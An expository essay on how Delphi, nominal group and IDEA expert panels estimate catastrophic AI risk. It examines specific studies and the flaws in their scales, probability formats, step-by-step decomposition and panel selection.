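# How Delphi, nominal group and IDEA panels go wrong when they estimate catastrophic AI risk

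## The three protocols and the AI risk panels that have used them

Structured elicitation is a way of getting numbers from experts when there is too little data to calculate them. The organisers put the same questions to several experts under fixed rules, give them at least one chance to revise their answers, and combine the results. Nuclear regulators and ecologists who assess environmental risks both use it. Three of the best-known procedures are the Delphi method, the nominal group technique and the IDEA protocol. Since 2022, researchers have used IDEA, Delphi and a close relative of Delphi to estimate the harm that AI systems might cause, including human extinction.

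### Why anyone asks a group

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that some of the feared events, such as people losing control of an AI system, have no precedent. Those that resemble older crimes still differ from them because the tools are new. Companies test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a score, but the score measures what a model can do, and someone still has to judge how much harm would follow. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) would like to calculate risk directly from capability, but they consider this infeasible because the links between the two are too complex,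 so they rely on experts to estimate how one leads to the other. They cite as precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

Data is scarcer for some AI risks than for others. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that records of past cybercrime can partly anchor an estimate. Misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, has no historical rate to start from, and their experts disagreed more about it.

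A single good expert's estimate is easier to get than a panel's, but it depends heavily on which expert is chosen. In the study by Murray and colleagues, cybersecurity specialists estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of an AI model. One question was about a model able to solve a hacking exercise that had taken the fastest human team about four hours. The organisers had told everyone to assume a 25% chance without AI. After discussion, the five people who answered gave 33%, 33%, 55%, 60% and 60%. Two of them therefore thought the AI model added eight percentage points and two thought it added 35, although all five had read the same material.

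Averaging removes some of this spread. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament on threats to humanity in 2022 and has since scored 38 of its short-term questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the median of all the forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation. But averaging can't remove an error that the whole group shares, because it only cancels errors that point in different directions.

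The Delphi, nominal group and IDEA protocols are each designed to keep the exchange of information that a meeting allows while limiting the influence of senior or loud members. In a meeting, one person may know of a case that the rest have missed, or notice that half the room has misread the question. But if the head of a well-known laboratory speaks first and says "about 20%", that number may sway the others' estimates, some may be reluctant to disagree, and the chair may record 20% as the group's view. *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol*, a set of slides by Hanea and Hemming, lists the faults that IDEA's designers wanted to guard against: dominant members, groupthink, overconfidence, anchoring (letting a number already seen influence a later estimate) and availability bias (judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind).

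The panel is the group of people whose estimates the organisers collect, and a round is one pass in which every member gives or revises estimates. A rationale is a member's written reason for an estimate. The aggregate is the single figure (such as a mean or median) or distribution that the organisers compute from all the estimates. Calibration is how closely the probabilities people state match how often such events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten occur. Measuring a person's calibration on probabilities takes hundreds of similar questions with known answers, according to Hanea and Hemming, but there are none about AI catastrophes.

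### Delphi

Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and colleagues developed Delphi in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In their first experiment, they asked seven experts to estimate, from the viewpoint of a Soviet planner, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. By the fifth questionnaire, the highest and lowest were within about a factor of two of each other. The experiment resembles the AI panels more than most later uses of Delphi do, because the experts had no past cases to count and nobody ever learned the right answer. It therefore showed that the estimates converged, but not whether they became more accurate.

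In a Delphi study, the organisers first send every member a questionnaire. Members answer alone and usually write a rationale for each number. The organisers then summarise the answers, typically as a histogram or as a median with a measure of spread, and remove the names from the rationales. In the next round, members receive this summary and the same questions, and keep or change their earlier answers. Organisers often ask members whose answers are far from the middle to explain why. They repeat the cycle for a preset number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

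Members never talk to each other. All information passes through the organisers, who decide how much of it to share and in what form. Members who see only a median learn where the others stand but not why. If they also receive forty anonymous rationales and take the time to read them, they may learn something about the subject.

Organisers differ on whether a Delphi panel should reach agreement. Hanea and Hemming list the search for consensus among the method's defining features, and many organisers set a threshold for it in advance, such as a minimum share of answers close to the median. Others want to know where experts still disagree after misunderstandings have been cleared up. Saeri and colleagues give both reasons for choosing Delphi. They describe it as a way to build consensus, but they also expect it to reveal real disagreement and to let experts who differed only because they had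 misunderstood a definition correct their answers between rounds. Delphi organisers compute the aggregate from the last round, usually as a median or mean that weights every member equally.

### The nominal group technique

André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven devised the nominal group technique around 1970 for people who plan public programmes. The name comes from its opening phase, when members sit in one room but work in silence, and so are a group in name only.

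In the nominal group technique, a facilitator reads out a question and everyone silently writes down ideas. The facilitator then takes one idea from each person in turn and writes it on a shared sheet, going round until nobody has more to add. Debate is not allowed at this stage, so a shy junior member gets as many turns as a famous one. Next the group discusses each item, mainly to clarify what it means and the arguments for and against it. Finally, each member privately ranks or scores the items, and the facilitator adds up the votes. The procedure takes one session of an hour or two with perhaps five to nine people.

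Unlike Delphi panellists, members of a nominal group know who is in the room and hear who proposes what. Only their final judgement is private. They don't need to agree, because the result is the sum of their votes.

That result is a ranked list, which is of little use to someone who needs a probability. In a 1973 experiment, David Gustafson and colleagues, including Delbecq, adapted the technique to probability judgements by having members estimate privately, talk, and estimate privately again. No published nominal group study appears to have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe this way. The evidence on the technique's strengths and faults comes from other fields. It is relevant to AI risk mainly because the IDEA protocol also has members judge privately, discuss openly, and judge privately again.

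### IDEA

Anca Hanea, Victoria Hemming, Mark Burgman and colleagues developed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) in the 2010s, largely at the University of Melbourne. Members estimate twice, first in the Investigate step and again in the Estimate step.

Members first study the question and the background material on their own and give a private estimate. The facilitator then shows the panel all the first estimates and leads a discussion, in person or online. Members say what evidence they relied on, question each other's reasoning and compare how they understood the question. Each member then gives a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, either weighting members equally or giving more weight to those who did well on test questions.

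IDEA differs from Delphi because its members talk to each other between rounds. Murray and colleagues, following Hemming, explain that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language, share evidence and make people think critically. Members do not have to agree, and the facilitator does not press them to. According to Hanea and Hemming, the private first estimate keeps members from anchoring on each other, the discussion reduces availability bias, and the anonymous second estimate limits both groupthink and the influence of dominant members. Whether the protocol has these effects is an empirical question, and there is a separate literature on feedback and discussion between rounds.

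IDEA also has its own way of putting a question. Suppose that the organisers want to know how many criminal groups would carry out a certain type of ransomware attack in one year if they had an AI model of a given ability. (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) They put the question in four parts, and an invented panel member might answer as follows:

1. What is the lowest plausible number of groups? 20.
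2. What is the highest plausible number? 80.
3. What is the best estimate? 40.
4. How confident is the member that the true number lies between 20 and 80? 60%.

People who start with a best guess tend to draw a narrow interval around it, so members here have to consider a low outcome and a high one first. The last part lets members choose their own confidence level, which Hanea and Hemming say reduces overconfidence compared with asking for a fixed level such as 90%.

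Because members choose their own confidence levels, their intervals are not directly comparable, as when one member gives a 60% interval and another a 95% interval. Before the discussion, the organisers therefore rescale every interval proportionally to a common level, usually 90%. For the invented member the factor is 90/60, or 1.5. The lower bound moves from 20 below the best estimate to 30 below it, and the upper bound from 40 above to 60 above, so the panel sees an interval from 10 to 100. Had the member been only 40% confident, the factor would have been 2.25 and the lower bound would have been minus 5 criminal groups. Hanea and Hemming list very low confidence levels as one of the method's practical difficulties.

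A deeper problem is that intervals are hard to interpret for the probability of a single event, which is what AI risk panels most want to estimate. A quantity such as the number of groups has a true value, which the interval either contains or misses. For the probability of a single event, Hanea and Hemming list only the first three parts of the question. The likely reason is that a one-off event either happens or doesn't, so no later observation can show that its probability was 4% and that an interval from 1% to 10% contained it. In their slides, they write that all is well if a probability is a relative frequency, and "otherwise we're in trouble". A panel can reasonably give an interval for the share of a thousand attacks that succeed. An interval around the probability of human extinction expresses something about the member's state of mind, but it is much less clear what would make it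 right or wrong.

### The AI risk panels

Most of what is known about how AI risk panels behave comes from four studies. They differ greatly in size and effort, and most of all in the questions panelists answered.

The largest of these panels is the Delphi by Saeri and colleagues, which grew out of the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a catalogue that sorts 1,725 documented risks into 24 groups. In September, October and November 2025 the organisers sent questionnaires to 272 experts in 37 countries. Except for one question about their overall concerns, members answered only about the groups in which they claimed expertise, so each group received 34 to 163 answers. For each group, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more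 than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". From the second round on, members saw histograms of the panel's answers, the anonymous comments, and summaries.

Without new safeguards, the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development. Under pragmatic safeguards, that figure fell to 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%. These are high probabilities for a five-year period, but Saeri and colleagues warn that they summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Readers also can't add them up to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the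 risks overlap and probably rise and fall together. Nobody asked the panel for the joint probability.

SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation, has run two panels under the IDEA protocol. The first, Murray and colleagues' malware pilot, was a two-hour online workshop. Experts looked at five hacking exercises from Cybench, a benchmark that ranks its tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. For each exercise, they estimated the probability that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware if that exercise was the hardest task its AI model could solve. They had only seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The organisers collected a single percentage each time and left out the bounds and the confidence question. Seven people answered everything, and the organisers discarded the answers of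 two experts who had misread the question.

The estimates rose from the assumed 25% without AI to 30–35% with the AI models of late 2024, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The second range is wide largely because the experts worked in two separate groups, whose final estimates were far apart. The organisers present the pilot as a trial of the method, and it is best read that way, because a handful of people with fifteen minutes per question can show where a procedure breaks down but can't provide much evidence about malware.

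SaferAI gave its second panel much more time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine took part. They considered one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. The organisers had divided it into about ten factors: the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks per group, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. Experts estimated these factors for AI models at five levels of ability. They answered the full four-part question and gave a rationale each time, so each person could have as many as fifty sets of answers to complete per round. They worked in their own time, met once online for a discussion led by superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a record of high accuracy on short-term questions), and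 then revised their estimates. In their paper on the methodology, Murray and colleagues estimate that one such scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

The organisers turned the answers into an expected annual loss in dollars, which rose steadily with the AI model's ability. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures at this stage. The same publication covers eight further scenarios, but the estimates for those came from language models simulating experts, not from a human panel.

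The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the oldest of the four panels and differs from the other three. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 of them specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They forecast answers to 59 questions on threats to humanity, including AI. Participants first made forecasts alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Superforecasters and specialists then debated online in separate groups, after which the organisers merged the groups and let them debate and revise again. In a last stage, participants could update their forecasts once more.

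The tournament resembles Delphi in its use of repeated rounds, written rationales and feedback, but differs in that participants argued directly with each other, in teams, and could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and that of human extinction at 6%. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most on AI, where the median for extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. Four months of debate did little to close the gap, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

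| Panel | Date | Size | Rounds | Question | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues: Delphi on 24 AI risks | September to November 2025, published June 2026 | 272 experts | 3 | How likely is each level of harm from each risk within five years? | At least 10% chance of catastrophe (for example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion lost) from 18 of 24 risks without new safeguards |
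| Murray and colleagues: SaferAI malware pilot | Published March 2025 | 7 experts answered all questions; organisers discarded the answers of 2 | 2 | How likely is a criminal group to create malware with an AI model of given ability? | 25% without AI, 30–35% with models of late 2024, 40–65% with a model that solves the hardest tasks |
| Murray and colleagues: SaferAI ransomware study | Published December 2025 | 9 experts | 2 | How does AI change the number, success and damage of ransomware attacks on smaller companies? | Expected annual loss rises with AI ability; experts differ most on quantities |
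| Karger and colleagues: Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June to October 2022 | 169 people | 4 stages | How likely are catastrophe and extinction, from AI and other causes, by 2030, 2050 and 2100? | Extinction from AI by 2100: median 3% among AI specialists, 0.38% among superforecasters |

Only the Delphi and tournament participants estimated the probability of a catastrophe. SaferAI's panels estimated the parts of a crime that already happens every day, so their members had more evidence to draw on, but their figures don't directly measure the risk of events on the scale of a million deaths. The Delphi and the tournament also set very different thresholds for a catastrophe. The tournament defined it as the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues mention that tournaments with this stricter definition have produced estimates between 0.01% and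 0.35% for 2030. Their own panel's estimate of 21.5% covers nearly the same years, but it concerns a different event and comes from different people.

Researchers called for more careful methods before most of these panels took place. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020), Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed how researchers had quantified threats to humanity. They found no single best method, but complained that people in the field kept citing figures from poor applications of each method when better ones were available. In *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies* (2023), Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten techniques from other safety-critical industries, including Delphi, and suggested how developers of advanced AI could use each one to assess catastrophic risks. They did not connect Delphi with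 the benchmark scores that developers already collect, a gap that Murray and colleagues cite as one reason for their pilot.

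## Defining the catastrophe and the scale for answers

The MIT Delphi's highest estimate, 21.5%, is roughly 60 to 2,000 times as high as the tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. Much of the difference could come from how the organisers defined a catastrophe. The format people use to write down a small probability can change the result even more.

### Ten kinds of harm on one scale

Saeri and colleagues wanted a single scale for all 24 risks, which ranged from leaked personal data to AI-designed weapons. They adapted it from two earlier scales, one by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and one by Simon Mylius. It has five levels and describes each level for ten kinds of harm: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, discrimination, violations of rights, damage to democracy,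 and loss of privacy. An outcome can therefore be catastrophic because of deaths, financial loss or one of the less tangible harms.

For each risk and scenario, however, members gave only one set of probabilities covering all ten kinds of harm. Readers therefore can't tell whether a member who answered 20% was thinking of mass death, a financial loss or the end of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some members may have focused on one kind of harm, for example because it was easier to quantify.

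This matters more because one threshold is much worse than the other. We can compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation uses roughly $13 million per death prevented. At that value, 1 million deaths are equivalent to $13 trillion, or 130 times the $100 billion that counts as a catastrophic financial loss. Using a lower value would not fix the scale, because the two thresholds match only at $100,000 per death.

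| Level | Deaths | Top of that range at $13 million per death | Financial loss | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | – | Under $10,000 | None, or slight irregularities |
| Minor | None, but up to severe injuries | – | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1.3 billion | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $13 trillion | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
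| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | No upper limit | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

A member who thinks about money therefore reaches the top level much sooner than one who thinks about deaths. The other columns have similar problems. The example of a catastrophic infrastructure failure is "multiple countries without power", which Spain and Portugal experienced for most of a day in April 2025. The description of catastrophic financial loss begins with "economic collapse", but $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output. Saeri and colleagues themselves suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

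The financial threshold for a catastrophe was originally $10 billion. In a pilot, six experts thought aloud as they filled in the questionnaire, and some objected that this was too low. Some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The organisers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left "severe" ending at $10 billion, so a member who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to choose. They accepted the gap because another level would have made the questionnaire more demanding, but they could have extended "severe" to $100 billion instead.

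The level descriptions also don't specify whether losses add up over the five years. One panellist wrote that, even with pragmatic safeguards, it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. As an annual figure this falls into the gap, but over five years it comes to $100 billion and counts as a catastrophe. Another panellist asked whether "harm" meant all the harm in which AI plays a part or only the harm it adds to what would happen anyway. The panellist's example was a statistical formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so they miss out on transplants and may die waiting. If the realistic alternative is a blood test that their insurance won't cover, it is unclear how many of the deaths to count.

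Some results are easier to understand if members were not thinking of a million deaths. Under pragmatic safeguards, the panel gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. One comment that Saeri and colleagues quote on this risk is about data centres consuming energy and straining resources. That could well cost $100 billion, but it is hard to see how it would kill a million people by 2030. Only 34 members rated this risk, so a few unusually worried people may also have raised the average.

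The scale had no suitable column for harm to AI systems, one of the 24 risks. The organisers told members to use the human rights column and adjust it. Several members replied that their ratings mainly reflected confusion about the question, and the organisers left this risk out of their main charts.

The second scenario was deliberately vague. Saeri and colleagues considered describing the safeguards more exactly, for instance as a share of national income, but feared that members would anchor on a number whose practical meaning even specialists wouldn't know. Members probably imagined different policies, so the drop in the estimate for dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12% depends partly on what each person thought "pragmatic" meant.

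Asking about deaths and money separately would remove most of these ambiguities, but it takes time. A member who rated every risk would have filled in 48 probability distributions, one for each risk under each scenario. Separate questions on all ten kinds of harm would have raised that to 480. A more practical choice is to ask only about deaths and financial loss, give each a threshold without gaps, and state whether the count covers one event or the whole period.

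Answers to a clearly worded question can still be misdescribed when others present them. MIT's *Severity & Concern*, a web page with charts of the Delphi results, describes the main figures as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", but they are average probabilities. An average of 21.5% could mean that everyone sees a moderate risk, or that about a fifth of the panel are certain of catastrophe and the rest see no risk.

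### How much the definition can explain

The Delphi and tournament results need not contradict each other, because the tournament set a higher threshold of about 800 million deaths. As a rough illustration, suppose that an event with twice the death toll is half as likely. Then killing 800 million people is 800 times less likely than killing 1 million, and the Delphi's 21.5% chance shrinks to 0.03%, well inside the tournament's range. Nobody knows how quickly the probability falls, and the Delphi's 21.5% covers much more than deaths. Organisers could test whether the thresholds explain the gap by asking the same people about both.

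Saeri and colleagues also compare their results with those from forecasting platforms and find them consistent within a factor of ten. The Metaculus question they cite is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its death threshold is a thousandth of the Delphi's, but its financial threshold is twice as high, so similar probabilities don't provide much support for either estimate.

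The choice of event also affects how much two groups seem to disagree. In the tournament, the specialists' median for human extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters', but for the death of a tenth of humanity it was about twice as high. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a more extreme case in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The institute brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, which was 250 times the sceptics' 0.1%. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, which included the loss of at least half the population together with a large drop in wellbeing, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

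Agreement can also result from wording. The worried group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics a 90% chance, that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Karger suspects the two groups may have imagined quite different machines, despite the careful definition.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

The Delphi's answers set limits on the probability that at least one of the 18 risks rated at 10% or more leads to a catastrophe, though the organisers didn't ask for that probability.

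Suppose first that the 18 risks are independent, so that a catastrophe from one makes the others neither more nor less likely. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all 18 is 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, or about 15%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85.

This figure is a minimum, because several of the estimates are above 10%. Using the published figures for the five most severe risks (21.5%, 21.0%, 18.0%, 16.6% and 12.8%) and 10% for the other thirteen raises it to 91%. The same calculation for all 24 risks under pragmatic safeguards still gives about 80%.

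If the risks are fully nested, no other risk causes a catastrophe unless dangerous capabilities also cause one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then the highest single estimate, which is 21.5%, or 12% under pragmatic safeguards. The panel's answers are therefore compatible with catastrophe being either unlikely or almost certain.

Most people would expect something in between, because the risks share causes. Suppose there is an even chance that AI development goes badly in general. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, none of them can. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 49%. If development goes badly in only one case out of four, and each risk then has a 40% chance, the figure drops to 25%.

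The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". This overlap makes full independence implausible, but we can't tell from it where between 21.5% and 91% the panel would have put its estimate. Members rated only the risks they knew about, so possibly no member believed everything the averages imply.

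It would have helped to ask each member how likely it is that at least one of these risks causes a catastrophe. The answer should be no lower than the member's highest estimate for a single risk and no higher than the sum of their estimates for all of them. If it falls outside that range, the organisers can ask the member to reconsider before the next round. They should check each person's answers rather than the group averages, because averages can be inconsistent when different people answered different questions.

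The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did ask about the total, and its superforecasters gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Their medians for AI, nuclear weapons and natural disasters other than disease were 0.38%, 0.074% and 0.0043%, which add up to less than half of the total. They may have expected the rest to come from pathogens and causes that nobody had listed, or they may not have checked that their answers to the separate questions were consistent. Medians for separate causes also don't have to add up to the median for the total, so only the individual forecasts could show what explains the gap.

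### Percentages, odds and comparison risks

People get little practice with probabilities below 1% in everyday life. Someone who thinks AI could conceivably wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't has to express that view as a number. On a percentage scale, the smallest whole number above zero is 1. Someone who means one in a million has to write 0.0001%, which looks oddly precise for a guess. Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and, by his account, then put it at about 15%.

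Members of the public also tend to give familiar numbers in surveys. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of 395 Americans, found median estimates of exactly 1%, 5% and 20% for human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years. It also describes an earlier survey in which the lowest available answer was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so respondents who ruled out extinction counted as giving it a 1% chance. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was around 1%, but the median was around 15%.

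The Forecasting Research Institute measured how much the answer format can change estimates. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. Their medians were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the tournament participants' figures. The institute then returned to the same group, showed them about ten events with known odds, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The events included dying from lightning, with a lifetime chance of 1 in 300,000, and a newborn becoming US president, with a chance of 1 in 10 million.

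The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than the corresponding percentage. The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Taken literally, the AI median means that extinction from AI is a third as likely as a particular baby becoming president.

The institute had changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A follow-up suggests that the examples mattered a good deal. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute left out the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. He thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may only want to say that the risk is very low, in whatever units the survey offers. If the second explanation is right, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million measures their belief, and an average of such answers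 mostly reflects the scale they were given.

By September 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or specialists. Both groups are probably less easily influenced, since many specialists already have a view on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But a much smaller effect would still be important. If a new format lowered the specialists' median for extinction from AI by a factor of ten, from 3% to 0.3%, and the superforecasters' median stayed at 0.38%, the largest disagreement in the tournament would disappear.

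Researchers can test whether odds and comparison risks make estimates more accurate only on events whose frequency they know. Karger tried this on Rodriguez during the interview. He asked her for the chance that a given person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she first guessed below 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common and raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer was about 1 in 50,000. The comparison brought her estimate much closer to that figure, but one person's guess is weak evidence that comparisons improve accuracy in general.

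Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, has been leading a larger experiment of this kind. Early results from a few hundred participants suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. Karger warned that this might not hold up in a larger sample, and said the researchers didn't yet know which methods worked best. Lightning deaths are also very different from an AI catastrophe, because they have a track record. Karger suggests approaching the harder questions in stages, for example by asking how likely lightning is to kill someone in 50 years, when new technology may have changed the risk.

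Another option is a logarithmic scale. Each step multiplies the probability by the same factor, so probabilities near one in a million get as much room as those near one in ten. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) uses bands that differ by a factor of ten and illustrates them with everyday events. Panel members can then express a very small probability by choosing a band instead of counting zeros.

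Examples used to illustrate probability bands need checking. Wisakanto and colleagues put seven heads in a row in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, although the chance is 1 in 128. One of their examples for the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is rolling two sixes with two dice three times in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 46,656 and belongs two bands lower. A panel member who used that example as a guide would overstate the risk by a factor of about 47 or more.

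Bands this wide also hide differences between larger probabilities. The top band runs from 10% to 100%, so the 18 Delphi risks at 10% or more would all have been in it. A better form might let members choose a band and then type a number within it.

Comparison risks and estimates quoted in briefing material can anchor panellists' answers. Leaving them out doesn't remove the problem, because panellists can also anchor on familiar numbers on a bare percentage scale. Organisers can at least measure the effect by randomly assigning half the panel to answer in percentages and half in odds, and by varying the lowest comparison risk. If the two halves' answers differ by a factor of ten, readers should know that before they see a combined figure.

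### Breaking the event into steps

Organisers can avoid asking for very small probabilities by asking about the steps that lead to a catastrophe, much as SaferAI split a ransomware attack into factors. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues combine the answers by simulation, repeatedly drawing random values from the experts' ranges. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose work they discuss, multiply three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. A panel member who answers 10% to each arrives at 1 in 1,000 without having to judge a probability that small directly.

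The available evidence often bears more directly on the steps than on the catastrophe itself, and the steps make disagreements easier to locate. Two members whose overall estimates differ by a factor of ten may find that they disagree only about whether criminals would use the capability.

But multiplying the steps' probabilities also multiplies their errors. If a member overstates each probability by a factor of two, the result is eight times too high with three steps and 64 times too high with six. The number of steps can bias the result even when each answer looks reasonable. People who are unsure often avoid extreme probabilities, so a member might write 60% for every step. The product would then be 22% with three steps, 5% with six and 0.6% with ten. By splitting the same scenario into ten steps instead of three, the organisers would have lowered the estimate by a factor of 36.

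Listing dangers separately can push the total up. Each named danger may seem to deserve at least a few percent, and the Delphi panel gave each of its 24 risks at least 5%, even under pragmatic safeguards. A panel that considered AI catastrophe as a whole might have given a lower total than those figures suggest.

Members also have to estimate each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. Suppose 20% of attackers get into a company's network and half of those lock its files, so 10% succeed overall. A member who overlooks the condition may write 10% for the second step, because 10% of all attackers lock files. The product is then 2%, a fifth of the correct figure. Leaving out an alternative route to the same harm also makes the total too low, even if the individual estimates are good.

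Murray and colleagues describe a related difficulty with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. High confidence in the conclusion requires even higher confidence in every part. If ten independent claims are each 95% certain, the chance that all are true is only about 60%. The researchers accept that this partly applies to their own method, but believe that ranges and simulation still allow confident conclusions. Simulation carries each expert's stated uncertainty through to the result, though it can't correct for a route to catastrophe that was left out or a probability estimated for the wrong question. To detect these errors, organisers could also ask members to estimate the probability of the whole event directly, and to explain any large difference from the product of the separate probabilities.

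Conditional questions can reveal inconsistent estimates even without a full chain. From May 2022 to October 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested "conditional trees", in which questions about nearer events branch towards a more distant one, such as an AI catastrophe. The sceptics in its group of 22 gave a 1% chance that by 2030 an independent body would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 1%. That branch contributes 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, which is a tenth of their overall estimate. To be consistent, their estimate for the other branch must be about 0.09%. Had they said 0.5% instead, the organisers would have known, without waiting until 2100, that at least one of the numbers was wrong.

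## Choosing the panel

A panel's average can be far from the average opinion in its field even if every member answers sincerely, because the experts who agree to take part may think differently from those who don't. Suppose that a field has 1,000 experts. Of these, 200 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and the other 800 put it at 2%. The average for the whole field is

0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 2% = 6.6%.

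The organisers invite everyone in the field. Experts who worry about the risk are more willing to spend time on it, so 40% of them accept, compared with 10% of the rest. The panel then has 80 worried members and 80 unworried ones, and its average estimate is 13.5%, about twice the field's. The median is even more sensitive to who accepts. It is 2% for the whole field, but one extra worried member would make it 25% for the panel.

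A larger panel would not fix this. With 160 members, the 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for chance variation in who joins the panel, runs from about 11.7% to 15.3%. In a field ten times as large, the same response rates would produce 1,600 members and an interval from 12.9% to 14.1%. The result would look more precise, but both intervals exclude the field's real average of 6.6%.

### Who answers surveys about AI

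Something similar happened in an early survey, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups to imagine AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to say how likely its long-run effect on humanity was to be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
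|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |

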